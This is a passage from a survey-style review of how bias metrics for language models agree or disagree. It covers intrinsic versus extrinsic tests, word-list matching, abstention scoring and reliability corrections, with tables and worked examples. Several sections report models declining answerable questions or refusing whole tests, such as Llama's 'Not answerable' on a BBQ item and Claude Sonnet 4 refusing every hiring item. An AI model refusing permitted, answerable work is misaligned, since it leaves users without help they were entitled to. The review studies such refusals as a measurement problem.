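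They ran every combination of task, metric and embedding method. The embeddings came from word2vec, which learns one embedding per word, or fastText, which also uses fragments of words.

| Task and bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall | None |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative correlation for precision |
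| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall, with dataset balancing only |

For English hate speech, WEAT showed no overall correlation with the gap in recall because pooling the results from two methods cancelled out opposite trends. The gap rose with WEAT when the researchers used Attract-Repel and fell with WEAT when they used dataset balancing. Lowering WEAT could therefore narrow or widen the gap, depending on the method. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing and should test finished systems directly.

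They suggested that the one clear success arose because WinoBias and WEAT both concern careers, so moving female words closer to career words directly helps a system link "she" with an occupation. With fastText, changing one word also affects others that share its fragments, which may be why the relationship disappeared.

### Matching the words

One objection to the hate-speech results is that there was little reason to expect English WEAT scores to predict a hate-speech detector's errors. The word lists concern careers and family, maths and art, and science and art. Embeddings could link maths with men without linking either sex with abuse.

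Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tried to correct mismatches of this kind. They compared 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and measured bias as the variance of each metric's scores across groups. With the unmodified metrics, correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic scores ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive.

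One of the intrinsic metrics was CEAT, an extension of WEAT to models whose embeddings depend on the surrounding sentence. Its usual lists of pleasant and unpleasant words concern sentiment, while several of the extrinsic metrics concern toxicity, so Cao and colleagues replaced the lists with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words. Of nine correlations between CEAT and toxicity metrics, eight rose and one stayed the same. The largest change was for gender in BOLD, where the correlation with the toxicity of the models' text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The correlation with the sentiment of that text fell for gender and race, as expected if the new words had shifted CEAT from sentiment to toxicity. The 0.91 calls for some caution because it is the highest of the recalculated figures and covers only the 12 models that could generate suitable text.

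Their other corrections did less:

| Correction | Metrics compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only racial groups that both metrics cover | StereoSet and regard for groups in BOLD text | −0.08 | 0.19 |
| Use only racial groups that both metrics cover | StereoSet and stereotypes in BOLD text | −0.18 | 0.08 |
| Take prompts from StereoSet instead of Wikipedia | StereoSet and stereotypes in generated text, for race | −0.18 | 0.02 |
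| Remove toxic and stereotyped prompts about religion | CEAT and sentiment of BOLD text | −0.42 | 0.11 |

All four correlations moved upwards, but none of them ended up strong.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that none of Cao and colleagues' 19 models had been debiased, so the models might vary too little in bias. For a cleaner test, they returned to word2vec and fastText and produced 45 sets of embeddings by applying the debiasing and overbiasing methods at many different strengths.

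They then took WEAT's words from the test data. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female occupations and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful and harmless tweets, and of the groups being compared. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across both kinds of embedding and across precision, recall and F1, a score that combines the first two.

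| Task | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with its usual lists |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech aimed at men or women | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, by dialect of the tweet | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For WinoBias, changing the word lists raised the correlation from almost none to very strong. With the usual lists, even the positive 2020 result for word2vec did not replicate. At least some of the well-known disagreement between WEAT and task performance therefore came from comparing different biases that were all called "gender bias".

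The size of the jump probably makes WEAT look better than it is, though, because Katô and Miyao also used expanded versions of the matched lists to debias and overbias the embeddings. In the matched condition they were directly moving the occupation words that WinoBias tests, while in the other condition they were mostly moving words for things like maths and poetry. The alteration, the intrinsic metric and the task therefore all involved the same kind of words in the matched condition, which a developer can't usually arrange. Even with a high correlation, embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 still gave a gap of around 0.1 in F1 on WinoBias.

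Matching the words barely helped for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that the two tasks are of different kinds. To resolve a pronoun, a system has to link "he" or "she" with an occupation, which is close to what WEAT measures. A hate-speech detector judges a whole tweet, and a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

The results are still consistent with a weak connection. If embeddings link men with hateful words, a detector should flag tweets aimed at men more readily. It would then catch more of the abuse in those tweets, which raises recall, but also flag more harmless ones, which lowers precision. The same reasoning predicts signs for the comparison of dialects. All eight correlations of matched WEAT with precision and recall gaps have the predicted sign. However, only the correlation of 0.33 is statistically significant, and the eight are not independent, so any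 real relationship is too weak to be of practical use.

### Templates and test sentences

Matching words is harder in models such as BERT, where a word has no single embedding. To score "nurse", a researcher has to put it into a sentence, and researchers usually used a template such as "This is the nurse", which was supposed to add no meaning.

In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption. They drew 20 random sets of ten occupations from each of two lists, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, and scored the sets with different templates. Neutral templates should have ranked the sets in much the same way, but many of the correlations were weak and some were negative. Scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" had a slightly negative correlation, even though the two templates contain the same words.

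Those scores used BERT's representation of the whole sentence. Scores from different templates agreed better when Delobelle and colleagues used the representation of the target word alone, so part of the inconsistency came from the choice of representation. An intrinsic metric that changes this much with a trivial rewording can't reliably track behaviour in any task.

They also compared intrinsic metrics with BiasInBios, a test in which a model predicts people's occupations from their biographies. A WEAT variant that uses the target word correlated strongly with BiasInBios, and CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. But the comparison included only five models, all closely related to BERT, which is too few to conclude much about either metric.

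Orgad and Belinkov applied an intrinsic metric called compression, which measures how easily a classifier can recover gender from a model's internal representations, to models trained to predict occupations from biographies. Some of the models were trained on data altered to reduce bias. When compression was measured on the biographies, its r² with an extrinsic score on the same task was 0.567, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.75 in size. When it was measured on WinoBias sentences, r² was 0.025, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16 in size. The two comparisons used the same models, intrinsic scoring rule and extrinsic scores, and differed only in the sentences used to measure compression.

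So a correlation between "compression" and "occupation bias" is specific to a particular pairing of dataset and scoring rule. Orgad and Belinkov recommend measuring intrinsic bias on data close to the task. This is sensible, but it removes much of the appeal of intrinsic metrics, which was that one easily computed score might predict bias in many tasks.

Extrinsic metrics can be just as unstable. Orgad and Belinkov correlated the gap in precision for each occupation with the percentage of women in that occupation in the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set. After they balanced the test set so that each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, it was −0.80 or −0.89, depending on how they balanced it.

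A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses as nurses. The test set also has 1,000 women and 1,000 men in other jobs, and the model wrongly labels 2% of these women and 1% of these men as nurses.

| Nurses in the test set | Precision for women | Precision for men |
|---|---|---|
| 90 women, 10 men | 81/101 = 80% | 8/18 = 44% |
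| 50 women, 50 men | 45/65 = 69% | 40/50 = 80% |

Both rows use the same model, but the gap favours women in one and men in the other. An intrinsic metric that correlated well with the first gap might correlate negatively with the second.

### Newer models

Most of the early work on language models used fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a task before testing it. This changes the model's internals, so an intrinsic score from before fine-tuning may be out of date. Hosseinpour's master's thesis from April 2026, *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, compared metrics for seven BERT-style models before and after fine-tuning for toxicity detection. The correspondences that stood out were all between scores taken after fine-tuning, including one between a version of CEAT and the gap in false positives.

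Developers now often adapt a model just by writing a prompt, which doesn't change its internals. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding weak correlations between internal bias scores and task behaviour under fine-tuning, and others finding stronger ones under prompting or in summarization.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) report the strongest result of this kind in *Bias after Prompting*. They argue that earlier studies found little correlation partly because they scored intrinsic and extrinsic bias in different ways. Their own study used the same WinoBias sentences and the same score for both. For each of 40 occupations, the score is how much more often a model chooses that occupation when the pronoun is male than when it is female. The intrinsic score is based on which answer the model gives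 a higher probability, and the extrinsic score on the answer it writes when prompted with a multiple-choice question. The correlation between the two scores was at least 0.94 for four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families.

With so much held constant, this is closer to Campbell and Fiske's idea of reliability than to agreement between different methods. The correlations are also computed across occupations within one model, so they show that a model's pattern of stereotypes persists under prompting, but not that the two versions of the test rank models alike. Sivakumar and colleagues' average scores suggest they may not. Llama 3 8B had the most intrinsic bias of the four models, but only the third most bias when the prompt included a few worked examples. The two versions put four of the six pairs of models in the same order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.33, but four models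 are too few for a firm conclusion.

On BBQ questions, the minimum correlation was 0.98 for age but only 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. On WinoBias, the correlation fell from 0.98 to −0.62 when the researchers told Llama 3 8B in the prompt that, for each pair of occupations, everyone in the stereotypically female one was a man and everyone in the stereotypically male one was a woman. The model's weights were the same, so no score taken from the model alone could have predicted its behaviour under both prompts.

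Sivakumar and colleagues' intrinsic score comes from a model's output probabilities. In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) instead located directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as "food", "positive" and "negative", then measured how much closer "food" lies to one sentiment than to the other. They compared this with four measures of uneven performance in judging the sentiment of reviews. The rank correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 for Gemma 2 9B and from −0.94 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B.

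Each of these figures covers only six concepts, so large swings are unsurprising. But on Llama, two of the extrinsic measures also had a correlation of −0.83 with each other, so no intrinsic metric could have had a strong positive correlation with both.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found a gap between the social status that current models associate with a surname and how they treat people who have it. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, divided 100 points of probability among levels of social status for people with various Chilean surnames. The models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with identical evidence under different surnames. The first task measures association through a prompt, not through the model's internals, but it serves the same purpose as WEAT in the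 older studies.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.20. The 95% interval by Fisher's formula is about −0.59 to 0.79, so the correlation alone is nearly uninformative. It would probably have been low anyway, because the effect on decisions hardly varied between models. In five of them, the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

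The sizes of the effects are better evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames a high-status probability 62 points higher than common ones, but scored the two groups of applicants almost identically. The applications contained clear evidence and explicit weights for scoring it, which limited how much a surname could affect the scores. But when Abdullah X removed the weights, no model showed a statistically reliable preference for elite surnames over common ones.

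## Comparing tests of answers and generated text

Studies have mostly found weak agreement among tests of a model's answers and generated text, even when the tests use the same sentences. Agreement is weak even though tests of both kinds measure something closer to what users see than WEAT does. In several cases, researchers traced part of the disagreement to a specific cause, such as how a test scores a model that declines to answer.

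### The same sentences under two tests

Subramonian and colleagues compared two ways of testing whether a model uses the wrong pronoun for someone. In a probability test, the tester puts each pronoun into a blank in a sentence and checks which version the model finds most likely. In a generation test, the model continues a text and the tester checks the first pronoun it writes. The study used three datasets:

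- **MISGENDERED** declares a person's pronouns, as in "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs". ("Xe" is a neopronoun, which some people use instead of "he", "she" or "they".)
- **RUFF** has no names or declarations. It uses the right pronoun once for, say, an accountant, and then has a blank where the next pronoun should go.
- **TANGO** uses the right pronoun in an opening sentence, which the model then continues.

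MISGENDERED and RUFF started out as probability tests and TANGO as a generation test, so Subramonian and colleagues converted each into the other kind. They cut the MISGENDERED and RUFF sentences off before the blank and had models continue them. For TANGO, they replaced the pronoun in the model-written passages with a blank. They then ran both versions of each test on six open models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families.

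Models passed one test and failed the other on 20.2% of instances. For "xe" the figure was 24.2%. The researchers also calculated a Matthews coefficient for each combination of model and pronoun. With the cut-off sentences, the coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.18 on MISGENDERED, and all but one were below 0.08. They ranged from −0.06 to 0.24 on RUFF and from 0.40 to 0.76 on TANGO.

Raw agreement can be high here even when the coefficient is near zero, because models get most items right and so the tests often agree by chance. If a model passes the probability test on 95% of sentences and the generation test on 90%, and its failures on the two are unrelated, the tests still agree on 86%. If every failure on the probability test were also a failure on the generation test, agreement would rise only to 95%, while the coefficient would rise from zero to 0.69.

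On MISGENDERED, a model's mistakes on one test barely predicted which sentences it would get wrong on the other. There is no coefficient for Mixtral 8x22B and "xe" because the model passed the probability test on every sentence.

Some conflict is unavoidable, because a probability test records only the model's top choice, while a generation test samples from all of them. If p* is the pronoun that wins the probability test, and the next word the model writes is a pronoun, the chance that it writes a different one is

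1 − P(p*) / ΣP(p),

where P is the probability the model gives each pronoun as the next word and the sum covers all the candidates. Say a model gives "xe" a probability of 0.3 and "he" and "she" 0.1 each. It passes the probability test for someone who uses "xe", but it will write a wrong pronoun 40% of the time. The probability test also takes account of the words after the blank, which the model might never have written itself.

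Subramonian and colleagues sampled five continuations per sentence but used only the first to calculate agreement. The five often differed, particularly for "xe", so some of the low agreement is probably due to chance in the sampling.

The conversion partly explains the higher coefficients on TANGO. The blank is in a passage the model wrote, so the words before it may already fit the pronoun the model chose. Subramonian and colleagues also had to discard TANGO passages without a pronoun, because there was nothing to replace with a blank. On the other two datasets, they counted a continuation without a pronoun as correct. They also conclude from the gap that models are unlikely to write sentences like those in MISGENDERED and RUFF, and that probability tests built on such sentences are therefore a doubtful guide to what users will see.

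Two of the researchers then read 2,400 continuations of MISGENDERED and RUFF sentences and labelled each one as correct, misgendering or free of pronouns. They gave the same label to 96% of the 200 continuations that both of them read. The automatic rule passed some continuations that misgendered people and failed some that did not. One continuation used "him" correctly for a man called Torre, but then gave Torre's pronouns as they/them and, a little later, she/her. The rule passed it because the first pronoun was right. The rule failed another continuation, about a male dietitian, because its first pronoun was "them", which referred to things that people write down.

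The readers also found behaviour that neither automatic test measures. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or occupation, and Llama 70B did this especially often for "xe". One continuation was just a list of numbers, which the rule would count as correct. Models also added gendered words that nothing in the text supported. For example, OLMo 7B wrote "Elizabeth is a girl" about an Elizabeth who uses he/him. Such additions were much more common on MISGENDERED, which uses names, than on RUFF, which uses occupations.

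Human readers are clearly better than the first-pronoun rule at finding misused pronouns, but their judgments don't settle what else should count as misgendering. When they checked the rule, the readers counted passages that avoid pronouns as free of misgendering. But if a model avoids one person's pronouns while using everyone else's, that person might consider it misgendering.

### One bias in different tasks

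Most tests don't share any items, so researchers compare them across models instead. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, did this for the link between gender and occupation. Their short test gives a model the words "accountant is" and adds up the probabilities of male next words, such as "he" and "boy", and of female ones. They compared it with three longer tasks in which the model writes:

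- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant;
- a user persona, the kind of short profile of an imaginary customer that product designers use;
- a simple paragraph about an accountant for people learning English.

Each model wrote at least 30 texts per task for each of 40 occupations. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

For each occupation, let m and f be the probabilities of a male and a female result, and s and a the probabilities of a result that fits the stereotype and one that goes against it. Lum and colleagues calculated three scores:

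- neutrality = average of |m − f|
- skew = average of (m − f)
- stereotype = average of (s − a)

If a model makes 20% of nurses and 90% of carpenters male, its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.7, but its skew is only 0.1 because the opposite gender gaps in the two occupations nearly cancel out.

Seven models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, had scores on both the short test and the longer tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between the short test and each task.

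| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine rank correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. But with seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the tests could be moderately related and still produce a table like this one. The models also come from only two families.

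Lum and colleagues then checked whether someone could use the short test to choose the least biased model for a longer task. Among the three Llama 2 models, the short test identified the right one in three of nine cases, the average expected from random choice. Among all seven models, it was right in none of the nine, but random choice would also miss every time about once in four attempts if the cases were independent. The definition of "least biased" is also questionable. For skew and stereotype, the researchers chose the lowest score even when it was negative, so a model that made nearly every character female would count as least biased on skew.

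The short test did better at a different task, predicting which occupations a given model would stereotype in personas and English exercises. Lum and colleagues scored the 40 occupations separately for each Llama 2 model, averaging over ten wordings of every prompt. Stereotype scores from the short test correlated at 0.67 to 0.89 with those from personas and English exercises. For bedtime stories the correlations were negative, from −0.20 to −0.65, so the occupations a model stereotyped most in the short test tended to be those it stereotyped least in stories.

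The strong correlations should be treated with some caution, because the figures for personas and exercises fell to between 0.01 and 0.24 when the researchers paired one wording of the short test with ten of the longer task, or the reverse. The drop is hard to explain, since using one wording of each gave 0.16 to 0.65. If the strong correlations hold, the short test could help someone decide which jobs to check in a model's personas, but it would be little help in choosing between models.

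The longer tasks didn't predict one another either. Across nine models, including GPT-4 and Mixtral, the average rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. So realism alone doesn't make any of these tasks a reference standard for the others. Lum and colleagues recommend testing a model on the task it will perform. They add that an English teacher shouldn't choose a model from the study's exercise scores alone, because nobody has validated those either.

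Tests can also differ in whether a model judges a stereotype or has a chance to produce one. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) compared the two using more than 2,400 pairs of English sentences about Nepali society. In one pair, the first sentence says that Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste system, may not enter temples, and the second says that temples welcome all castes. Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, rated their agreement with each sentence from 0 to 100. A model showed explicit bias on a pair if it agreed more with the stereotypical sentence. The models also completed open-ended prompts, and Pandey and Chhetri measured how often the completions were stereotypical.

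Explicit agreement was a weak and often negative predictor of biased completions. The average bias score was 0.36 to 0.43 for explicit agreement, depending on the models' sampling settings, and 0.74 to 0.755 for completions. Of the three stereotype categories, race had the lowest explicit agreement but was among those with the most biased completions. A developer who used only the agreement test might therefore conclude that race needed the least work.

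The size of the gap is weaker evidence, because the agreement test depends heavily on how the researchers wrote the sentences. A model's agreement that Dalits may not enter temples might reflect reports of such discrimination in its training data rather than endorsement of it. Another pair contrasts the claim that Tharu men are naturally good at farming and not at studies with the claim that many Tharu men excel academically. A model could prefer the second sentence only because its wording makes it much easier to accept, since "many" allows for exceptions and "naturally" makes the first claim stronger.

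Baswa, Agarwal and Harshangi (2026), who work for the AI company Enkrypt AI, tested seven models for caste bias with about 45,000 prompts across seven tasks. A model that refused to choose between castes for a leadership role still linked upper castes with purity and lower castes with poor hygiene when it filled in blanks. Bai and colleagues found a similar contrast for GPT-4 between BBQ and word association. One plausible explanation is that developers train models to handle questions that are obviously about prejudice, and this training has less effect on tasks where the prejudice is harder to spot.

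### How tests score cautious answers

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often makes models more cautious. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) tested 30 models with more than a million prompts and found that the main effect of this tuning was to make models abstain from answering. How a test scores these non-answers can therefore greatly affect which models look biased.

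*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can change a ranking. The study ranked five models (Flan-T5 XL, Granite 3 8B, Mistral Large, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B) by three methods. It used the same 31 nationalities throughout to make the comparison fair.

- **BBQ.** The score was the share of questions that the model answered correctly.
- **A language model as judge.** The models answered about 350 loaded questions on each topic, such as why people of some nationality "always act so entitled". The judge rated each answer from 0 (extremely biased) to 10 (unbiased), and answers rated below 6 counted as biased.
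- **Sentiment.** The models responded to about 300 prompts that differed only in the nationality or gender they mentioned. A classifier rated the sentiment of the responses, and the score was based on the largest difference between any two groups.

For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on sentiment. Mistral Large did well only on BBQ.

Berrayana and colleagues illustrate the difference with one BBQ item. In it, a speaker invited a British friend and an Iranian friend to an event and wishes only the Iranian had come, because the other friend was rude to all the guests. The question is "Who is a rude guest?" Mistral Large chose the British friend, which is the correct answer in BBQ. Llama 3.1 8B replied "Not answerable" and got no credit.

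The same caution would improve Llama's scores on the other two tests. A model that declines to explain why some nationality is entitled has not endorsed the stereotype, so a judge should rate the answer highly. If the model gives the same careful reply about every nationality, the sentiment classifier's scores will not differ between nationalities. The same tendency to avoid commitment can therefore make a model look biased on BBQ and fair on the other tests.

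Berrayana and colleagues defend Llama's answer, "Not answerable", by arguing that someone can be rude on one occasion without being a rude person. That seems generous, because the question is about a guest at this event and the description says who was rude. But the answer doesn't favour either nationality, so it looks more like a reading error or excessive caution than bias. The problem is using accuracy to measure fairness. BBQ's own bias score would not have penalised the answer.

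Caution doesn't explain all the differences between the rankings. For gender, Flan-T5 XL ranked first by the judge's ratings and last by sentiment. Asked why men are obsessed with sports, it replied "They are competitive", which the judge rated 7, counted as unbiased. A Llama model's longer answer about historical, social, cultural and psychological factors was rated 5, counted as biased. Berrayana and colleagues suspect that the word "obsession" in Llama's answer affected the judge's rating. If anything, the short answer seems to accept the stereotype more than the longer one does.

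The judge was Llama 3.1 70B, one of the five ranked models, so it also graded its own answers. The sentiment score is weak for a different reason, because its 300 prompts are spread over 31 nationalities and leave about ten responses for each. With so few responses, the largest gap among the 465 possible pairs of nationalities would be well above zero by chance even for an unbiased model. A model whose writing varies more in tone would tend to get a worse score for that reason alone. Berrayana and colleagues compared the rankings by eye and did not report a correlation coefficient, which would have been very uncertain with only five models. The study is therefore mainly useful for the individual answers it explains.

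### Tests of the same kind

If different formats were the main cause of disagreement, metrics with similar formats should agree. Asgari, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using seven metrics, eight models and nine collections of text. They introduced the Metric Agreement Score, which measures how similar the bias rankings from different metrics are. When it is low, changing the metric changes the ranking. They also introduced the Model Agreement Score, which measures how similar the rankings are for different models. A pattern of bias found in one model may not hold in another if this score is low.

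Metrics in the same family were often independent of each other. HONEST, which counts hurtful words in completions, was independent of metrics that rate the toxicity of generated text, although both score what a model writes. Among metrics based on probabilities, the Context Association Test from StereoSet had no correlation with Language Modeling Bias. Results from eight models are weak evidence that two metrics are independent in general. The HONEST result is still plausible, because a word list can miss hostile passages and flag harmless ones.

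Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek also reversed the bias rankings found in most of the other models. Asgari and colleagues conclude that a method for reducing bias in one model may not work in another. Because of such reversals, adding or removing a single family of models could noticeably change the correlations between metrics across a panel.

One reason similar metrics disagree is that their items cover different things. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) tested this explanation on the gender items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The two datasets came out at around the same time, use crowd-written sentences, and measure how often a model prefers the stereotypical version. The test used 19 older models, four of the BERT type and 15 versions of them debiased by other researchers. The rank correlation between the two datasets was only 0.325, which is not statistically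 significant.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar removed or rewrote faulty items, such as a StereoSet sentence about a "young/old" grandfather that concerned age, not gender. They also made every pair differ only in gender and scored both datasets with the same pseudo-likelihood method. The correlation rose to 0.447. One debiased version of BERT still chose the stereotype in 49.5% of CrowS-Pairs items, which is almost exactly neutral, but in 61.5% of StereoSet items.

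They then sorted the remaining 410 items into four kinds of gender stereotype: personality traits, attitudes and beliefs, roles and behaviours, and physical characteristics. Roles and behaviours made up 53.5% of CrowS-Pairs but only 22% of StereoSet. They balanced the datasets so that all four kinds counted equally, weighting each item by one divided by the number of items of its kind. This raised the correlation to 0.667. A second way of calculating the pseudo-likelihood gave a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.289 for the original items, 0.346 after editing and 0.571 after balancing.

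The result supports the idea that two metrics can disagree because they sample different parts of the same broad construct. But the size of the improvement is uncertain. With 19 models, Fisher's formula gives an approximate 95% interval of −0.01 to 0.75 for the edited datasets and 0.31 to 0.86 for the balanced ones. The 19 models are also variations on four originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 19 unrelated models would.

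Balancing also changes how much individual items matter. After editing, CrowS-Pairs had 187 items, of which only about 22 concerned personality traits or physical characteristics. These items determine half of the balanced score, so replacing a few of them could change it considerably.

The agreement between the datasets also varied greatly by kind of stereotype:

| Kind of stereotype | Rank correlation between StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs |
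|---|---|
| Personality traits | 0.787 |
| Physical characteristics | 0.511 |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 0.477 |
| Roles and behaviours | 0.303 |

Balancing reduced the weight of roles and behaviours in CrowS-Pairs from more than half to a quarter. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving less weight to the stereotypes on which the two datasets agreed least. A shortage of items in CrowS-Pairs probably doesn't explain the low correlation for roles and behaviours, since it has about 100 of them. The category may be too broad, since it covers everything from occupations to whether girls are good at outdoor activities.

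## Separating noisy scores from different constructs

The two main explanations for a weak correlation between two bias metrics are that the metrics measure the same construct with a lot of random error, or that they measure different constructs. More items would reduce the error, but if the constructs differ, someone has to decide which one matters. Both explanations can be true at once, so the practical task is to estimate how much of the disagreement could come from random error.

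### How reliability limits correlation

To estimate error, researchers check how well a metric agrees with itself. They split its items at random into two halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. This split-half correlation, r, understates the reliability of the whole test, because each half has fewer items and therefore more error. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

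reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

If the halves of a 40-item test correlate at 0.25, the full test has an estimated reliability of 0.5/1.25, or 0.40.

Error in either metric pulls the correlation between them towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If the reliabilities are R₁ and R₂ and the errors are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

The true correlation is what researchers would find with unlimited items. Two metrics of the same construct, each with a reliability of 0.40, have an expected observed correlation of only 0.40. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates the true correlation, but the estimate becomes very unstable when either reliability is close to zero.

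*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changed eight models' answers to individual questions, and found almost no correlation between the changes in different models. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, each model's pattern of changes had a reliability of at least 0.75. By the formula above, a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as at least 0.22, so noise alone could not explain results near zero.

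*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* reports a similar case in its comparison of nine persuasion tests. Eight of the tests had reliabilities of at least 0.80 across fifteen models, yet their rankings had an average correlation of just 0.25. Even if every reliability were exactly 0.80, correcting for unreliability would raise that average only to about 0.31. The tests evidently rank models on different things, including their willingness to do the task. Some models refused certain tasks, mostly manipulative ones, and scored zero for each refusal, which lowered agreement by about a quarter.

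Reliability depends on the panel as well as on the test. In the simplest model,

reliability = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance).

Suppose a metric's error variance is 1. On a panel of models whose true scores also have a variance of 1, its reliability is 0.5. On a panel of more similar models, whose true scores have a variance of 0.1, its reliability falls to 0.1/1.1, about 0.09, although the items and the error variance are the same. Two equally reliable metrics of one construct would have an expected correlation of 0.5 on the first panel and 0.09 on the second. This effect, called range restriction, is a particular problem for panels of leading models, whose bias scores are often close together.

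### Ten metrics on ten leading models

Guey and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations for bias metrics. Their ten tests cover 40 occupations with 268 items in total. BBQ, BOLD, WinoBias, Discrim-Eval and the hiring test have appeared above. The other five work as follows:

- BiasAsker asks the model to compare two groups.
- Marked Personas has the model write descriptions of people.
- OpinionQA is a survey of opinions about work.
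- BiasLab asks whether the model agrees with pairs of mirrored statements.
- Reference Letters counts words about drive and warmth in letters that the model writes.

The table gives the results for eight of the ten. The third column is the share of random redraws of the items in which the average score kept its sign.

| Metric | Average signed score | Sign kept | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | +0.57 | 100% | 0.39 |
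| WinoBias | +0.27 | 98% | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | +0.19 | 100% | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | 0.00 | 51% | −1.89 |
| BOLD | −0.04 | 90% | −0.09 |
| Reference Letters | −0.04 | 52% | −0.23 |
| Hiring | −0.37 | 100% | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | −0.38 | 95% | 0.11 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that all eight metrics detect bias, because the 95% interval for each metric's average absolute score lies above zero. This test is lenient, because noise alone pushes absolute scores above zero. Discrim-Eval passes with an average absolute score of 0.04, even though its signed average changes sign in about half of the redraws of its items. The signed averages are better evidence. Five of them are well away from zero and keep their sign in at least 95% of redraws.

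The other two metrics, BBQ and BiasAsker, were saturated, meaning almost every model got nearly the same score. On BBQ, differences between models accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in scores. On BiasAsker, the median model answered "equal" 98% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash did so only 45%. BiasAsker's reliability of 0.39 comes almost entirely from that one model. A saturated metric can't rank models, so Guey and colleagues left both out of their main ranking test. Desai and colleagues also checked all 56 of their benchmarks for saturation before comparing them.

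None of the reliabilities is high. The negative ones mean the two halves of a test ranked the models in roughly opposite orders, and the Spearman-Brown formula can push such values below −1. Guey and colleagues read them all as "no usable signal". Even the better figures are very uncertain. Hiring, which has only 12 items, has a 95% interval of −0.54 to 0.97.

They then ranked the models by absolute score on each of the eight metrics. The rankings cover nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused every item in the hiring test. (Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, next to the bias score.) Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match, was 0.07 (p = 0.83). Unrelated rankings would average about 0.12, and W had to exceed 0.23 to be significant.

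However, strong agreement was unlikely with such low reliabilities. WinoBias and Hiring are the most reliable pair, and the attenuation formula caps their expected correlation at √(0.57 × 0.56), or about 0.56. If all eight metrics measured one construct, the average expected correlation would be about 0.10, counting negative reliabilities as zero. For m metrics with an average rank correlation of r̄, W equals [1 + (m − 1)r̄]/m, so W would be about 0.21. This rough calculation suggests that the test would more likely than not have missed significance even if the metrics measured a single construct.

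Using absolute scores may also have hidden some agreement, because dropping the signs can reverse a correlation, as it did for metrics A and B earlier. Most models have positive scores on WinoBias and negative ones on Hiring. Across the nine models, absolute scores on the two metrics correlate at −0.59, but signed scores correlate at 0.54, just below the limit of 0.56.

One pair of metrics over nine models is weak evidence, and the figure drops to 0.39 without Mistral Large. But when Guey and colleagues repeated the whole ranking test with signed scores, W rose from 0.07 to 0.21 (p = 0.09). They attribute the rise to metrics that tilt in the same direction, not to agreement about which model is most biased. That explanation holds if "most biased" means furthest from zero. But a tilt that moves every model equally can't change a ranking, so the rise is tentative evidence that the metrics partly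 agree about which models lean more towards men or the stereotype.

### Adding six weaker models

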